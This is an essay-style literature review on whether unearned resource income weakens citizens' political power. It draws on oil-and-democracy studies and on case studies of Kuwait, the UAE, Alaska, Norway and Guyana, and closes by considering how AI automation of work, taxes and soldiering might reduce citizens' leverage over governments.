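Smith and Waldner argue in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that particular events in the history of the Middle East and North Africa explain what looks like a worldwide resource curse. The region weighs heavily in the data, since six of the eleven long-standing oil producers in one of Andersen and Ross's main comparisons are in the Middle East. Lall's reanalysis of the 2001 study also suggests that part of the original correlation came from differences between regions.

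The pattern does extend beyond the Middle East. Ross finds that from 1960 to 2008, no autocracy with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico successfully moved to democracy. Russia, Angola and Gabon were among those that failed. Wiens and colleagues also report that their results hold after adjusting for the Middle East. But a regional adjustment only roughly addresses an argument about how particular states came into being, so the worldwide average remains in dispute. Studies that follow the same countries as their oil income changes are less exposed to this problem.

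### Why democracies seem to fare better

Even researchers who agree that there is a resource curse mostly find it in autocracies. Wiens and colleagues tested whether the effect differs between autocracies and democracies, using data on 166 countries from as early as 1816. They decided against fixed effects, which would have compared each country only with itself over time. Because 58 of the countries had always been autocracies and 25 had always been democracies, that model would have dropped all 83, including the stable oil dictatorships that the theory is about.

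Their model estimates the chance that a country is a democracy this year from its situation last year. Leaving out the other influences they adjust for, it has the form

log-odds of democracy = a + b × D − 5.13 × R + 4.88 × D × R

where R is resource income as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), and D is 1 if the country was a democracy last year and 0 if it was not. The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In an autocracy the last term is zero, so resources count with the full weight of −5.13. In a democracy the two resource terms nearly cancel, leaving −0.25. The table applies these weights to an autocracy with a 5 percent chance of becoming a democracy within a year and to a democracy with a 99 percent chance of remaining one.

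| Last year's regime | Chance of democracy at the start | If resources rise from 5 to 10 percent of GDP | If resources rise from 25 to 50 percent of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocracy | 5% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| Democracy | 99% | 99.0% | 98.9% |

The effects are statistically significant in autocracies but not in democracies. The effect of a lasting rise in dependence also accumulates. If resources rise permanently from 5 to 5.5 percent of GDP, an autocracy's chance of being a democracy ten years later falls by nearly 14 percent.

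Lall disagrees about democracies. In his reanalyses, oil has made them more likely to collapse since 1980, though perhaps only if they are poor. He reran estimates from a 2012 book by Ross and found a statistically significant effect in democracies with incomes below $5,000 per person but not in richer ones. The estimated effect is slightly larger in the richer group, at 0.13 compared with 0.12, but its margin of error is three times as wide. Rich democracies have collapsed too rarely for these data to show whether oil makes collapse more likely.

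Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, compared individual countries with synthetic controls, weighted mixes of other countries like the mix of states that Jones and Marinescu used for Alaska. Colombia's mix, for example, is 88 percent Spain, with small shares of Zambia, Tanzania and Nepal. If a country and its mix move together for years and then diverge after an event, the gap estimates the event's effect.

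Masi and Ricciuti studied what happened to democracy after a country's oil discoveries peaked, after which it finds less new oil each year. They suspected that leaders would then try harder to keep control of what remained. Of the 12 countries they could match well, most ended up less democratic than their synthetic versions. Cameroon scored −4 on a democracy scale from −10 to 10, while its synthetic version scored 6. In Brazil the harm faded within about a decade, and Gabon became more democratic after mass protests forced reforms in 1990.

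Colombia and India, the only two countries that had been highly democratic beforehand, showed no significant change. Masi and Ricciuti judged significance by repeating the analysis on comparison countries that had no such peak, and found false effects as large as the gaps for Colombia and India. This fits what Wiens and colleagues found, but it rests on two countries that depended little on resources. In the years before the peak, resource rents averaged 2.3 percent of GDP in India and 6.6 percent in Colombia, compared with 40 percent in the Republic of Congo and 48 percent in Gabon. Malaysia, the next most democratic country, was left out because no mix of other countries resembled it closely enough.

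Studies of how governments use the money suggest why institutions might matter. Ross describes research finding that deposits in tax havens rose with oil and gas rents in autocracies but not in democracies. Masi, Savoia and Sen (2024), in *Is there a fiscal resource curse?*, examined 62 developing countries from 1995 to 2015. Higher rents from concentrated resources such as oil were associated with a weaker ability to collect other taxes, except where legislatures, courts or similar bodies effectively limited the executive's power. Masi and colleagues think such bodies can audit the budget and warn against neglecting the tax system. If so, strong institutions protect the tax base as well as elections, and citizens keep some of the bargaining power that comes from paying for their government.

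### What happens when oil production declines

If oil income lets governments ignore their citizens, governments should become more responsive when that income falls. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, tested this in 36 countries where oil production per person peaked and then fell for at least ten years. Production can peak long after discoveries, which Masi and Ricciuti studied. In the Republic of Congo, for example, discoveries peaked in 1984 and production in 1998. The two studies' opposite results don't conflict, because Masi and Ricciuti followed countries whose oil income may still have been growing, while Andersen, Hamang and Ross followed countries that were losing it.

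Before the production peak, these countries' democracy scores followed the group's average trend. Fifteen years after it, they were about 9 points above that trend on a 100-point scale. Ten years after their peaks, 33 of the 36 had made gains. The increase was about 13 points in countries that peaked after 1980, when more of the oil money had been going to governments, and about 20 points in the six largest producers among them. With so few countries, the margins of error are wide, and the difference between larger and smaller producers could be due to chance.

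Other changes happened in roughly the order that rentier theory predicts. Government revenue began to fall a year after the peak and was down by about 10 percent of GDP after ten years. Over the first six or seven years, pro-democracy protests became more common and elections more competitive. Governments did not respond with more violence, and their use of violence fell sharply after about ten years. Andersen and colleagues suggest that rulers short of money were unable or unwilling to crack down.

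The main finding held after excluding all thirteen countries where a coup, war or other upheaval near the peak could have affected democracy, such as Muammar Gaddafi's 1969 coup in Libya. However, some of the largest gains came in countries with other reasons to change, including Hungary, where one-party rule ended as it did in neighboring countries.

The result also depends on the comparison group. Countries whose oil peaked after 1980 had been falling further behind countries without oil in democracy until the peak, when the gap stopped growing. They remained much less democratic than the rest of the world. Declining oil therefore seems to have stopped the damage, but there is less evidence that it reversed it.

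This study by Andersen and colleagues is the best country-level evidence here that a government's need for money gives its citizens power, because it follows the same countries as their governments come to need money again. The finding is harder to apply to established democracies. The sample includes Norway, Britain, Denmark and the United States, but such countries had little room to improve on the scale of democracy. The results hardly changed when the researchers removed the most and least democratic countries, so the finding comes mainly from countries in between.

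### Windfalls in Brazilian towns

Politicians in a democracy can become more corrupt or harder to replace without the democracy collapsing, and studies of regime change would not detect this. Researchers can detect it by comparing Brazilian municipalities, which all hold elections under the same national laws. Some receive much more money than others for reasons unrelated to how well their mayors govern. Ross reviews the main studies.

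Fernanda Brollo and her colleagues studied federal transfers to towns. The transfers jump at certain population sizes, so a town just above a cutoff gets more than an almost identical town just below it. The federal government also audits randomly chosen towns, which gives a measure of corruption that doesn't depend on rumor. According to Ross, a 10 percent increase in transfers raised the corruption that auditors found by 10 to 12 percentage points. Mayors also became more likely to win re-election, and candidates for mayor were less educated.

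These transfers come from taxes that people pay elsewhere in Brazil, not from oil, so the harm doesn't seem to depend on anything specific to the oil industry. A mayor can apparently get away with more when the town's residents didn't supply the money, as the experiments on taxation suggest. But a larger budget might also leave more to steal, whoever paid for it, and the transfer study can't fully separate these explanations.

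Francesco Caselli and Guy Michaels found that towns with oil revenue reported spending more on public goods and services, but much of the money went missing, probably through patronage and embezzlement by top officials. Residents' living standards improved little. Joana Monteiro and Claudio Ferraz found that oil money helped sitting mayors stay in power, but only for one election. Voters may have taken a few years to notice that they were getting little for the money, and they could then vote the mayors out.

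Ross counts seven studies of local windfalls, in Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and the United States, and all suggest that windfalls help elected local officials stay in office longer. In mineral-rich parts of India, higher mineral prices also led to more victories by candidates with criminal records. Voters might keep a mayor because they like what the money buys, so longer terms alone don't show that citizens have lost power. But that explanation is less convincing when corruption also increases and candidates are weaker.

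Towns are also an imperfect model for a country. A mayor cannot command an army or rewrite the constitution, and federal auditors and courts oversee what towns do. A similar windfall would probably do more damage if it went to a national government, which has no higher authority overseeing it.

### What this implies for a rich democracy

The evidence makes it unlikely that a rich democracy would stop holding free elections just because it began to receive moderate resource rents. Wiens and colleagues mention Canada, Norway, Britain and the United States, which all had strong democratic institutions before oil became an important source of revenue. The local studies suggest that the more likely harms are waste, corruption and politicians who are harder to remove. Voters can correct these as long as elections work, though perhaps slowly.

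Rich democracies also tend not to replace all their taxes with resource money. Masi and colleagues cite research on American states, which found that for each extra dollar of resource revenue, states collected 25 cents less from other sources, spent 43 cents more and saved 32 cents. Residents of these states therefore went on paying most of their taxes. That limits the harm, but it also means we can learn little from these states about a government that no longer needs taxpayers.

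The same problem affects the most reassuring country-level result. Wiens and colleagues calculate that doubling a very high level of resource dependence would have almost no effect on a democracy, but they note that no democracy in their data was that dependent. They list Norway as the most dependent, with resource income averaging 7.3 percent of GDP. Their estimate for a democracy where resource income is 25 or 50 percent of GDP is therefore an extrapolation from countries that were far less dependent.

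Venezuela may be a partial exception. Smith and Waldner note that oil arguably financed decades of democracy there, which is evidence that a country can rely heavily on rents and still hold competitive elections for a long time. But that democracy has since collapsed, so Venezuela supports both the hopeful and the fearful interpretation, and one country can't settle what would happen elsewhere.

Time is another limit. If governments began to collect most oil rents only in the 1970s, data ending in 2006 cover little more than thirty years of rent-funded democracy. Most voters in those years had grown up expecting to work and pay taxes, and their governments still needed them to do both. The established democracies in these studies coped with moderate rents while their citizens remained economically necessary, but none was a rich democracy that drew most of its revenue from rents and had little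 need for its people's work.

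## Societies whose citizens live partly on income they did not earn

In a few places, many citizens already live partly on money that a natural resource or other people's work provides. Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) come closest to an economy that doesn't need its citizens' labor, because foreigners hold most private jobs and oil pays most citizens' salaries. Alaska gives residents a yearly share of its oil wealth, Norway keeps its oil money in a public fund, and Guyana began producing oil only in 2019. We can compare these places by how much unearned income each citizen gets, who does the work, who can change the payment, and what citizens have done when someone threatened it.

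### Two Gulf monarchies

Kuwait has about 1.5 million citizens and far more foreign residents, whose right to stay generally depends on an employer. Argaam's *Evaluating the Fiscal Impact of Public Sector Compensation in Kuwait* reports that 83.6 percent of nationals work for the government, which pays 41 percent more than private employers. The public wage bill is $32.4 billion a year, or about $21,000 for every citizen, including children, though some of it goes to foreign employees. Wages and subsidies together come to roughly $41,000 per citizen. In Fair Observer's *From Minneapolis to Kuwait*, Bryn Barnard estimates that a citizen's benefits are worth $33,000 to $60,000 a year, depending on what one counts.

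Not all of this is unearned, since government employees do some work for their pay. But the state creates many of the jobs to share out oil money, so a Kuwaiti government salary is partly a wage and partly a transfer. The Emirates have a similar system. Swenson and Schmoll's *Ballots over Barrels* (2026) puts the share of Kuwaiti and Emirati citizens in public employment at 80 to 90 percent. Even Gulf nationals who work for private firms often receive a state supplement, as the political scientist Michael Herb says in Arab Times' *The Gulf’s shift away from oil is slow* (2026).

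Living on oil money does not necessarily make people politically powerless. For most of the time since 1963, Kuwait has had a strong parliament, the elected National Assembly, which could propose laws, question ministers and vote them out of office, although the emir, the hereditary ruler, chose the prime minister. The United Arab Emirates, which also lives on oil money, has only an advisory council. The rulers of the seven emirates appoint half its members, and voters whom the rulers select choose the rest.

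*A Nation of Bureaucrats* (Herb 2009) explains how this difference affects whose interests shape policy. In both countries, businesses outside the oil industry pay little tax and employ few citizens, so citizens have little immediate stake in them. A new hotel brings a Kuwaiti teacher more traffic but no higher salary. Kuwait's parliament represented people like this teacher, and many observers saw it as an obstacle to private-sector growth. Emirati citizens had little say, so policy followed the interests of investors, especially the ruling families, who profit from hotels and ports. *The Wages of Oil* (Herb 2015) contrasts Dubai's plans for a global business center with Kuwait's influential parliament.

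Kuwaitis got their parliament partly because their ruler needed them for legitimacy abroad rather than for taxes. Orient XXI's *Kuwait. Parliament’s suspension jeopardizes an exception in the Gulf* traces the parliament to the years around independence in 1961, when Iraq claimed the country and the emir hoped a constitution would make his state look legitimate. Kuwait's merchants were also demanding a share of power. Later emirs suspended parliament from 1976 to 1981 and from 1986 to 1992, but restored it both times under popular pressure. After Iraq invaded in 1990, Kuwaitis made restoring parliament one of their main demands in talks with the exiled royal family.

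Voters used this power to protect their own benefits. After oil prices fell, parliament agreed in 2016 to raise electricity prices for businesses and for apartment buildings, where many foreigners live, but exempted citizens' own homes. Oil workers went on strike that April against planned pay cuts, and oil output fell by more than half. They returned to work after three days, although the government had not promised to drop the cuts. The government then raised petrol prices. The emir dissolved parliament in the resulting dispute, and opposition candidates won almost half the seats in the election that followed. Parliament also blocked a law that would have let the government borrow abroad. According to Orient XXI, this forced the government to draw on savings meant for future generations.

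Emiratis had no comparable way to resist. Their government ended petrol subsidies in 2015 and introduced a 5 percent value-added tax in 2018, with little public opposition. When 133 people petitioned for an elected legislature in 2011, the authorities jailed several activists, stripped others of their citizenship and raised public salaries. The two populations had similar incomes from the state but very different political leverage, so that income alone can't explain how much leverage people have.

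### Kuwait after May 2024

On May 10, 2024, Kuwait's new emir, Meshal al-Ahmad al-Sabah, dissolved parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. The constitution required new elections within two months, but he did not call them. According to International IDEA's *Kuwait's Emir dissolves parliament and suspends part of the Constitution* (2024), the decree gave legislative power to the emir and his government and removed parliament's right to review emergency decrees and constitutional amendments.

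Many Kuwaitis had lost patience with parliament. DW's *Kuwait* (2024) noted that the country had just held its fourth election in four years. In a survey by the research network Arab Barometer a few months earlier, 66 percent of respondents said parliament was hindering the government, but the same share valued parliament's role in checking the government. When parliament was suspended this time, there was no popular campaign to restore it. Orient XXI mentions the arrest of three former members of parliament, which may have discouraged others from speaking out, but also notes that opposition to the earlier suspensions took time to develop.

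The government then began withdrawing citizenship on a large scale, a more drastic step than cutting benefits. New Lines Magazine's *Kuwait Is Stripping Its People of Citizenship at an Unprecedented Rate* cites a count of 71,059 cases between March 2024 and mid-April 2026, or 4.6 percent of citizens. An anonymous Kuwaiti academic told the magazine that as many as 300,000 people could be affected, including relatives whose citizenship depends on someone else's, but that figure is much less certain.

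Officials say they are correcting fraud and illegal dual nationality. New Lines Magazine found that most of those affected had become citizens legally. The largest group was foreign-born wives of Kuwaitis. An estimated 31,703 of them lost their citizenship in two months. Many had given up another nationality to become Kuwaiti. One mother had lived on a state allowance for widows and housewives and expected that she could not pay her rent without it.

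ADHRB, a human rights group, reports in *Kuwait’s citizenship law overhaul amid mass revocations and growing human rights concerns* (2026) that people who lose citizenship can also lose their passport, public services and government job. The interior minister said wives could regain their benefits only "if their security file is clean." Most of the women who had agreed to speak to New Lines Magazine later withdrew or asked it to delete what they had said. Their caution illustrates Pettit's point about power that officials can use at will.

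Barnard thinks Kuwait is reducing the number of people it has to support. The government does need money. *Kuwait mulls new taxes to lower its growing budget deficit* (The New Arab, early 2026) reported a projected deficit of about $20.5 billion, with oil providing 79 percent of government income. But giving benefits back to women with clean files would reduce the savings. Kuwaitis who spoke to New Lines Magazine mostly blamed the emir's views or a plan to weaken democracy. Some citizens from long-established families had also campaigned for years to revoke others' citizenship. When members of parliament proposed after the 2016 election that judges should control revocations, a group of these citizens helped defeat the proposal.

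The war between the United States and Iran that began in February 2026 was an unplanned test of whether rulers treat people better when they need them. While Iranian missiles and drones were hitting Kuwait, its government stopped announcing citizenship revocations each week and softened its language. Days after the ceasefire, it revoked the citizenship of more than 2,000 people. This fits the idea that rulers are more careful when they need public support, but the government may also have paused the announcements because officials had more urgent work during the attacks.

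Since then, the government has sharply limited what courts can do about its decisions, under a decree-law that took effect in April 2026. In July it ended naturalization altogether. Semafor's *Kuwait continues to tighten citizenship rules* (2026) reports that new rules in August took away naturalized citizens' right to vote after 30 years. There is currently no parliament to elect. Private wealth doesn't guarantee protection, since a billionaire was among another 415 people who lost their citizenship in October, according to The National's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of 415 people in latest crackdown* (2026).

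People who are still Kuwaiti citizens have kept most of their income so far. In March 2025 the government issued by decree a borrowing law that parliament had refused to pass. But in its 2026 staff report, the IMF was still urging Kuwait to introduce VAT, cap public hiring, reduce the pay advantage of government jobs and raise fuel and electricity prices. After two years without a parliament, the government had not made these changes, perhaps because it fears how citizens would react or because low taxes and secure jobs help keep them quiet.

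That restraint may not last. The World Bank expects Kuwait's economy to shrink by 6.4 percent in 2026 because the war has disrupted oil exports, though it predicts a strong recovery in 2027. Citizens will also find it harder to see where the money goes if oversight weakens. According to Arab Times' *Kuwait Cabinet reviews security threats, business reforms and major policy changes* (2026), the cabinet approved a higher threshold for State Audit Bureau oversight on December 1, so the bureau will presumably leave more spending unreviewed.

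### Alaska's dividend

Alaskans, who have competitive elections, have tried to defend a cash payment. In 1976 they approved a constitutional amendment that puts at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into a Permanent Fund. Politicians can invest the fund's principal but can't spend it. Governor Jay Hammond wanted to share some of the earnings with residents, partly to give them a reason to protect the fund from politicians. The first plan paid more to people who had lived in Alaska longer, but the US Supreme Court struck it down. In 1982 every eligible resident received $1,000. The state had abolished its income tax two years earlier.

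The constitution protects the fund's principal but doesn't mention a dividend. An ordinary law set the dividend at about half of the fund's average earnings over five years. For decades the legislature followed this formula, and many residents came to regard the payment as theirs by right.

In 1999, after oil prices fell, the state asked voters whether it could use some of the fund's earnings to balance its budget. It promised to pay dividends first, but many people expected the plan to shrink their checks. About 83 percent voted no, and politicians dropped the plan even though the vote was only advisory. As Hammond had intended, people who received a check every year protected the fund.

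Voters were less successful at protecting the dividend after oil prices collapsed in 2014. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for dividends, cutting each check from around $2,050 to $1,022. A state senator and two former legislators sued, but in 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that the legislature has to approve the dividend each year, like other spending, and that the governor can veto it. A 2018 law also let the state regularly spend the fund's earnings on public services, so schools and dividends now compete for the same money.

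Walker was well behind in the polls when he dropped his re-election campaign in 2018. Mike Dunleavy won after promising to pay the full dividend and make up for past cuts to it. In 2019 he vetoed more than $400 million in other spending, including money for the state university and health care. Opponents began a campaign to remove him from office, and he reversed many of the spending cuts. That year's dividend was $1,606, far less than he had promised.

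High oil prices allowed a record payment of $3,284 in 2022, shortly before Dunleavy won re-election. In the same election, about 70 percent of voters rejected a convention to rewrite the state constitution, which some of its supporters had promoted as a way to guarantee the dividend. By 2025 the check had fallen to $1,000, while the old formula would have paid almost four times as much. The first check, in 1982, was also $1,000, but it bought more than three times as much.

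Voters helped remove a governor who cut the dividend, but they couldn't restore it. The reason may have been disagreement among voters rather than a loss of political leverage. In 1999 most of them wanted the same thing, but once protecting the dividend meant cutting schools or bringing back an income tax, they disagreed, and elected politicians chose a compromise. The compromise was especially hard on poor people, since $1,000 is 5 percent of a $20,000 income but only half a percent of a $200,000 income.

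Alaskans were also in a much stronger position than Kuwaitis. The research on the state's labor market found that most had wages. A smaller dividend therefore didn't leave them dependent on the governor. They could sue him, campaign against him and move to another state without giving up their citizenship.

### Norway's fund

Since 1996 Norway's government has put its oil and gas revenue into a fund that invests abroad. At the end of 2025 the fund was worth about 21 trillion kroner, or roughly $375,000 per resident. Under a 2001 guideline, the government should on average spend only the fund's expected return, now estimated at 3 percent a year. It currently spends about $10,000 per resident from the fund each year. Most of this goes through the general budget to services such as hospitals, schools and pensions, and citizens receive no direct dividend.

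This is more money per person than Alaska has ever paid, but Norwegians receive it as better services and lower taxes than they would otherwise have. Most adults work and pay high taxes on their income and spending, so the government still needs a productive population. Norway therefore shows only that a democracy can manage very large rents while its people work.

Parliament could also spend the money faster, because the guideline isn't in the constitution and parliament decides every year how much to take from the fund. The Progress Party won many votes by calling for more spending of oil money, but it broadly kept to the guideline when it governed from 2013 to 2020. Norwegians thus rely on an agreement between parties that compete for their votes, and they have not had to defend the arrangement against a serious attempt to take it away.

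### Guyana's first years of oil

Guyana, a country of about 800,000 people in South America, had a much weaker democracy when ExxonMobil found oil off its coast in 2015. Swenson and Schmoll report that income per person has tripled since production began in December 2019, and that the national budget more than quadrupled between 2020 and 2025. Oil provides over 37 percent of government revenue. Foreign companies run the offshore fields, but Guyanese people still do most of the country's other work.

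Guyana also nearly lost its democracy as the oil money was about to arrive. The government lost a confidence vote in December 2018 and delayed the election that should have followed. After the election in March 2020, officials altered the results to favor President David Granger, who conceded only after five months of pressure from courts, neighboring countries and Western governments.

Swenson and Schmoll don't think oil was the main cause. Politics in Guyana had long divided along ethnic lines, and the party list with the most votes takes the presidency, even without a majority. Granger's party had rigged elections decades before anyone found the oil. A former auditor general told them, "oil or no oil, the problem would have been the same." They interviewed only 11 people, so they can't rule out that the prospect of controlling so much money made Granger's side more determined to stay.

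They also find that Guyana has not become a rentier state. Police spending has grown more slowly than the budget, and the share of workers in public jobs rose only from 22 percent in late 2017 to 23 percent in early 2021. The job figures are weak evidence because they end little more than a year after production began, before the government had spent much of the oil money.

The money has since begun to reach people directly. In 2024 the government announced free university education, lower electricity bills and a one-off cash grant of $1,000 per household, later changed to about half that amount for each adult. To pay for its plans, it raised the limit on how much it could take from the national oil fund. It had already changed the fund's rules in 2021, only two years after the previous government created the fund to restrain politicians, and any party with a parliamentary majority can change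 them again.

Nobody has yet threatened to take the grants away, so we don't know whether Guyana's citizens would defend them. But voters used the September 2025 election to ask for more. The government won a larger majority, while a new party that promised people a bigger share of the oil money came second. Its leader, a businessman, was under American sanctions for bribery and tax evasion. Swenson and Schmoll warn that if the government is too careful with the money, voters who see little of it may turn to politicians with less respect for democracy.

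### What seems to separate the cases

| Place | Democracy before the money | Who does most of the work | Who can change the payment | What citizens did when someone threatened it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | No | Foreigners | Emir and cabinet, by decree since 2024 | Resisted through parliament and a strike until 2024; little open protest since |
| UAE | No | Foreigners | Rulers | Little open resistance |
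| Alaska | Yes | Residents | Legislature and governor, every year | Stopped a plan in 1999; could not reverse the cut of 2016 |
| Norway | Yes | Residents | Parliament, every year | No serious threat so far |
| Guyana | Yes, but fragile | Residents | Any majority in parliament | No threat so far; many voted for a larger share |

The political institutions a society has before oil income arrives seem to matter, as statistical research on oil and democracy suggests. Norway and Alaska already had independent courts and real elections, which limited what their politicians could do as they argued over the money. Kuwait's parliament was powerful for the region and could block laws, but it couldn't stop the emir from shutting it down, because he chose the government and commanded the army.

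Citizens' share of the work follows almost the same pattern. A general strike by citizens would stop nearly everything in Norway. In Kuwait it would close ministries and reduce oil exports, as in 2016, but leave most shops and building sites open. But Kuwait also relied heavily on foreign workers in the 1980s, and its citizens still got their parliament back. Work may give citizens leverage, but they have other sources of leverage too.

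The effect of legal control over the money is easiest to judge in Alaska, because the same politicians faced two different rules. The state constitution protects the fund's principal but not the dividend, and politicians halved the dividend while leaving the principal alone. That suggests a constitutional guarantee can help. But the emir of Kuwait suspended his country's constitutional guarantee of elections. Such guarantees are worth most where courts can enforce them against the government, and people in those places usually already have other ways to defend themselves.

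Five cases can't show which of these explanations is right. Norway and Alaska have nearly every advantage at once, while the Emirates have almost none of them, so any of the explanations could account for the difference. Kuwait and the Emirates make a better comparison because they have much in common, but they are only one pair. In 1992, Kuwait was a good example of people who lived on oil money and still forced their ruler to restore elections. By 2026 it had become the best example of the opposite, although its citizens still relied on oil money and foreigners still did most of the private work.

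## How much political power has come from being needed

Whether a ruler gives in to citizens' demands, as Kuwait's did in 1992, depends partly on the consequences of refusing. A government that refuses may face strikes, unpaid taxes, deserting soldiers, a revolt or defeat at the next election. If these would hurt the rulers more than conceding would, they have a reason to concede even if they don't care about the people asking.

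"Gradual Disempowerment" and "The Intelligence Curse" both predict that AI would make it easier for those in power to refuse people's demands. How much easier depends on how much of people's power has come from their work, taxes and military service, rather than from voting and organizing, which they could still do without a job.

### The threat of revolt

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, asked why rich elites in nineteenth-century Europe gave the vote to poorer people who could then tax them. In their model a rich minority governs and a poor majority can overthrow it. A revolt always succeeds but destroys part of the economy, and the poor share what remains. If the elite offers them nothing, their condition for revolting simplifies to

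μ > s

where μ is the share of the economy that would survive a revolt and s is the share of national income the poor already receive.

Suppose the average income is $20,000 and 80 percent of people are poor, with $10,000 each. If 48 percent of the economy would survive a revolt and the poor would share it equally, each of them would end up with $12,000. They would gain by revolting, so the elite has to offer them something to prevent it. Suppose also that people would move their assets into production the government can't tax if the tax rate rose above 40 percent. Taxing everyone at 40 percent and sharing the money equally would raise a poor person's income to $14,000.

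The elite could promise to pay this and stay in power. But the poor can threaten a revolt only in some years, perhaps after a lost war or during a slump, and the elite has no reason to keep paying once the danger passes. If the threat arises in one year out of ten, and people value each future year at 90 percent of the year before, the promise is worth no more to the poor than a steady $10,760, so they would still revolt. Giving them the vote solves the problem, because the majority can then set the tax every year. If the poor could threaten a revolt in eight years out of ten, the promise would be worth up to $13,280, and the elite could prevent a revolt without giving up power.

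Acemoglu and Robinson use this result to explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, built a welfare state in the nineteenth century but became a democracy only in 1919. Britain and France had weaker labor movements and extended the vote earlier. German men could vote in national elections from the 1870s, but parliament could not appoint ministers and landlords controlled much of the rural vote. A population that can always threaten unrest may therefore receive a reliable income without gaining much political power.

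In this model, the elite fears the poor because they could seize its property, even if they aren't useful to anyone. If AI reduced ordinary people's earnings, s would fall and a revolt would look more attractive, at least until machines took over policing and made revolt hopeless. The model also assumes that an elite can't take the vote back. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that coups happen, but think it is hard to exclude people once they have formed parties. So the model explains why rulers might give people the vote under threat, but it can't tell us whether people would keep the vote if the threat later disappeared.

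British history fits the model fairly well. After years of riots, the prime minister, Earl Grey, presented the reform that became law in 1832 by saying "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." In the 1850s Lord John Russell tried several times to extend the vote to better-off workers, but most members of Parliament saw no need. A slump and riots in London's Hyde Park changed their minds, and the reform of 1867 increased the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. But politicians can exaggerate a danger to sell a reform they want for other reasons. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values and competition between parties also mattered, especially in extending the vote to women, which is a large exception to the model.

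*Workers of the World, Unite!* tests the theory on European countries from 1820 to 1938 and finds strong support for it, along with some evidence that wars led to voting reform. It measures the threat of revolution in each country by revolutionary events in neighboring countries, which helps because unrest at home can be a response to a reform already under way. But a revolution next door may also spread democratic ideas, and this measure can't easily separate the effect of those ideas from the effect of fear.

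Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* quotes the economist Roger Congleton, who objects that governments passed these reforms under existing constitutional rules, that many reforms did not follow a large revolt, and that many large demonstrations had no obvious effect. The first two points are compatible with the theory that rulers reform because they fear revolt, since such rulers should act before a revolt starts. That also makes the theory hard to disprove.

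A more damaging objection is that people don't revolt just because they would gain from it as a group. Someone who stays at home avoids the risk of being shot and still benefits if the revolt succeeds. Acemoglu and Robinson avoid this problem by assuming that the rebels can exclude anyone who didn't take part from the benefits. Apolte criticizes them for focusing on inequality and leaving out the difficulty of acting together in *Why is there no Revolution in North-Korea?* (2010). If Apolte is right, a population's power depends on how well it can organize as well as on how badly its rulers treat it.

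### Adding up the costs of refusal

A simple sum can combine revolt with the other costs. Suppose a large group asks for something that would cost the government C. The government concedes if

S + T + M + (p × L) + (v × W) > C

Here S is the output lost to strikes, T is the tax lost, and M is the cost of losing soldiers. A revolt has probability p and would cause a loss of L. Refusal also lowers the government's chance of re-election by v, and staying in office is worth W to the government. Each term is measured by what the government would pay to avoid that loss.

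Suppose the group wants $25 billion a year. The table uses invented amounts, in billions of dollars, and each column keeps the changes from the columns before it.

| Cost of refusing | Today | AI does the work | AI companies pay the taxes | Machines replace soldiers | Machines replace police |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lost tax | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lost soldiers | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
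| Risk of revolt | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Lost votes | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 40 | 28 | 19 | 15 | 11 |
| Response to a $25 billion demand | Concede | Concede | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

The government still concedes when strikes no longer matter, because refusing would carry $28 billion in other costs. It begins to refuse once it no longer needs the group's taxes. Real governments depend heavily on taxes from work. Dorrell reports in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* that taxes on employment provided just over 67 percent of government revenue in the United States in 2024, and 46 percent in Britain. Some workers have already used strikes to slow their own replacement. Hollywood screenwriters won limits on studios' use of AI in 2023 after a strike of almost five months, and American dockworkers later won protection against fully automated equipment.

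In the last column, votes account for $10 billion of the remaining $11 billion, and that $10 billion might grow. If nearly everyone lived on a public payment, a dispute over the payment could dominate the election, and refusing might lower the government's chance of re-election by 30 percentage points instead of 10. With W at $100 billion, votes would then be worth $30 billion, and the government would concede even though it no longer needed anyone's labor, taxes or military service.

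But votes only count if leaders who lose an election leave office. If there were only a 40 percent chance that they would, the $30 billion would shrink to $12 billion and the government would refuse again. Leaders who ignore an election today risk strikes, mutiny and revolt, and automation removes those risks in the example. Acemoglu (2019), in *Institutional Change and Democratization*, distinguishes the formal power that law gives people from the power they have in practice because they can act together. It is hard to know how long people would keep their formal power if they lost their power in practice.

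AI could also make concessions easier to afford. In a much richer economy, $25 billion a year might be a trivial expense, and rulers might keep paying it to avoid even a little trouble. But they would give up more by sharing control of the government, since office is worth more when it comes with AI revenue. An elite might therefore keep paying people a generous income long after it had stopped giving them a real say in government.

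### Strikes and protest movements

The sociologist Adaner Usmani thinks strikes explain the spread of democracy better than the fear of sudden rebellion. In Marxist Sociology Blog's *Democracy and the Class Struggle* (2019), he argues that governments defer to the rich because their revenue depends on investment. Investors can withhold money on their own, but workers have to withhold labor together, which is easier for miners who share a pit than for servants who each work in a different house.

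Usmani measured this capacity by the share of the working-age population employed in manufacturing, mining, construction and transport. Using data on dozens of countries over much of the modern period, he found that countries became more democratic as this share grew, other things being equal. A strong landlord class was one of the main obstacles to democracy. Landlords can't move their land to escape taxes, and they often relied on undemocratic laws to keep their workers.

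Employment in these industries is only a rough measure of power. It tends to rise with cities and factories, which may help people organize for other reasons, and it doesn't show whether workers could legally strike. The later history of rich countries also complicates the argument. Manufacturing fell from about 30 percent of American jobs in the early 1950s to about 8 percent now, yet Americans still vote their governments out. Perhaps people need less leverage to keep democracy than to win it. But truck drivers, nurses and programmers can still withhold their work, so the decline of factory jobs doesn't show what would happen if hardly anyone could.

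In *Who Revolts?*, Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig (2019) recorded which social groups dominated opposition movements around the world from 1900 to 2006, then compared how often democracy followed. Democracy followed more often when industrial workers dominated the movement than when other groups did or when there was no organized mass opposition. This result held up well when they adjusted for other explanations, but the evidence for middle-class movements was mixed.

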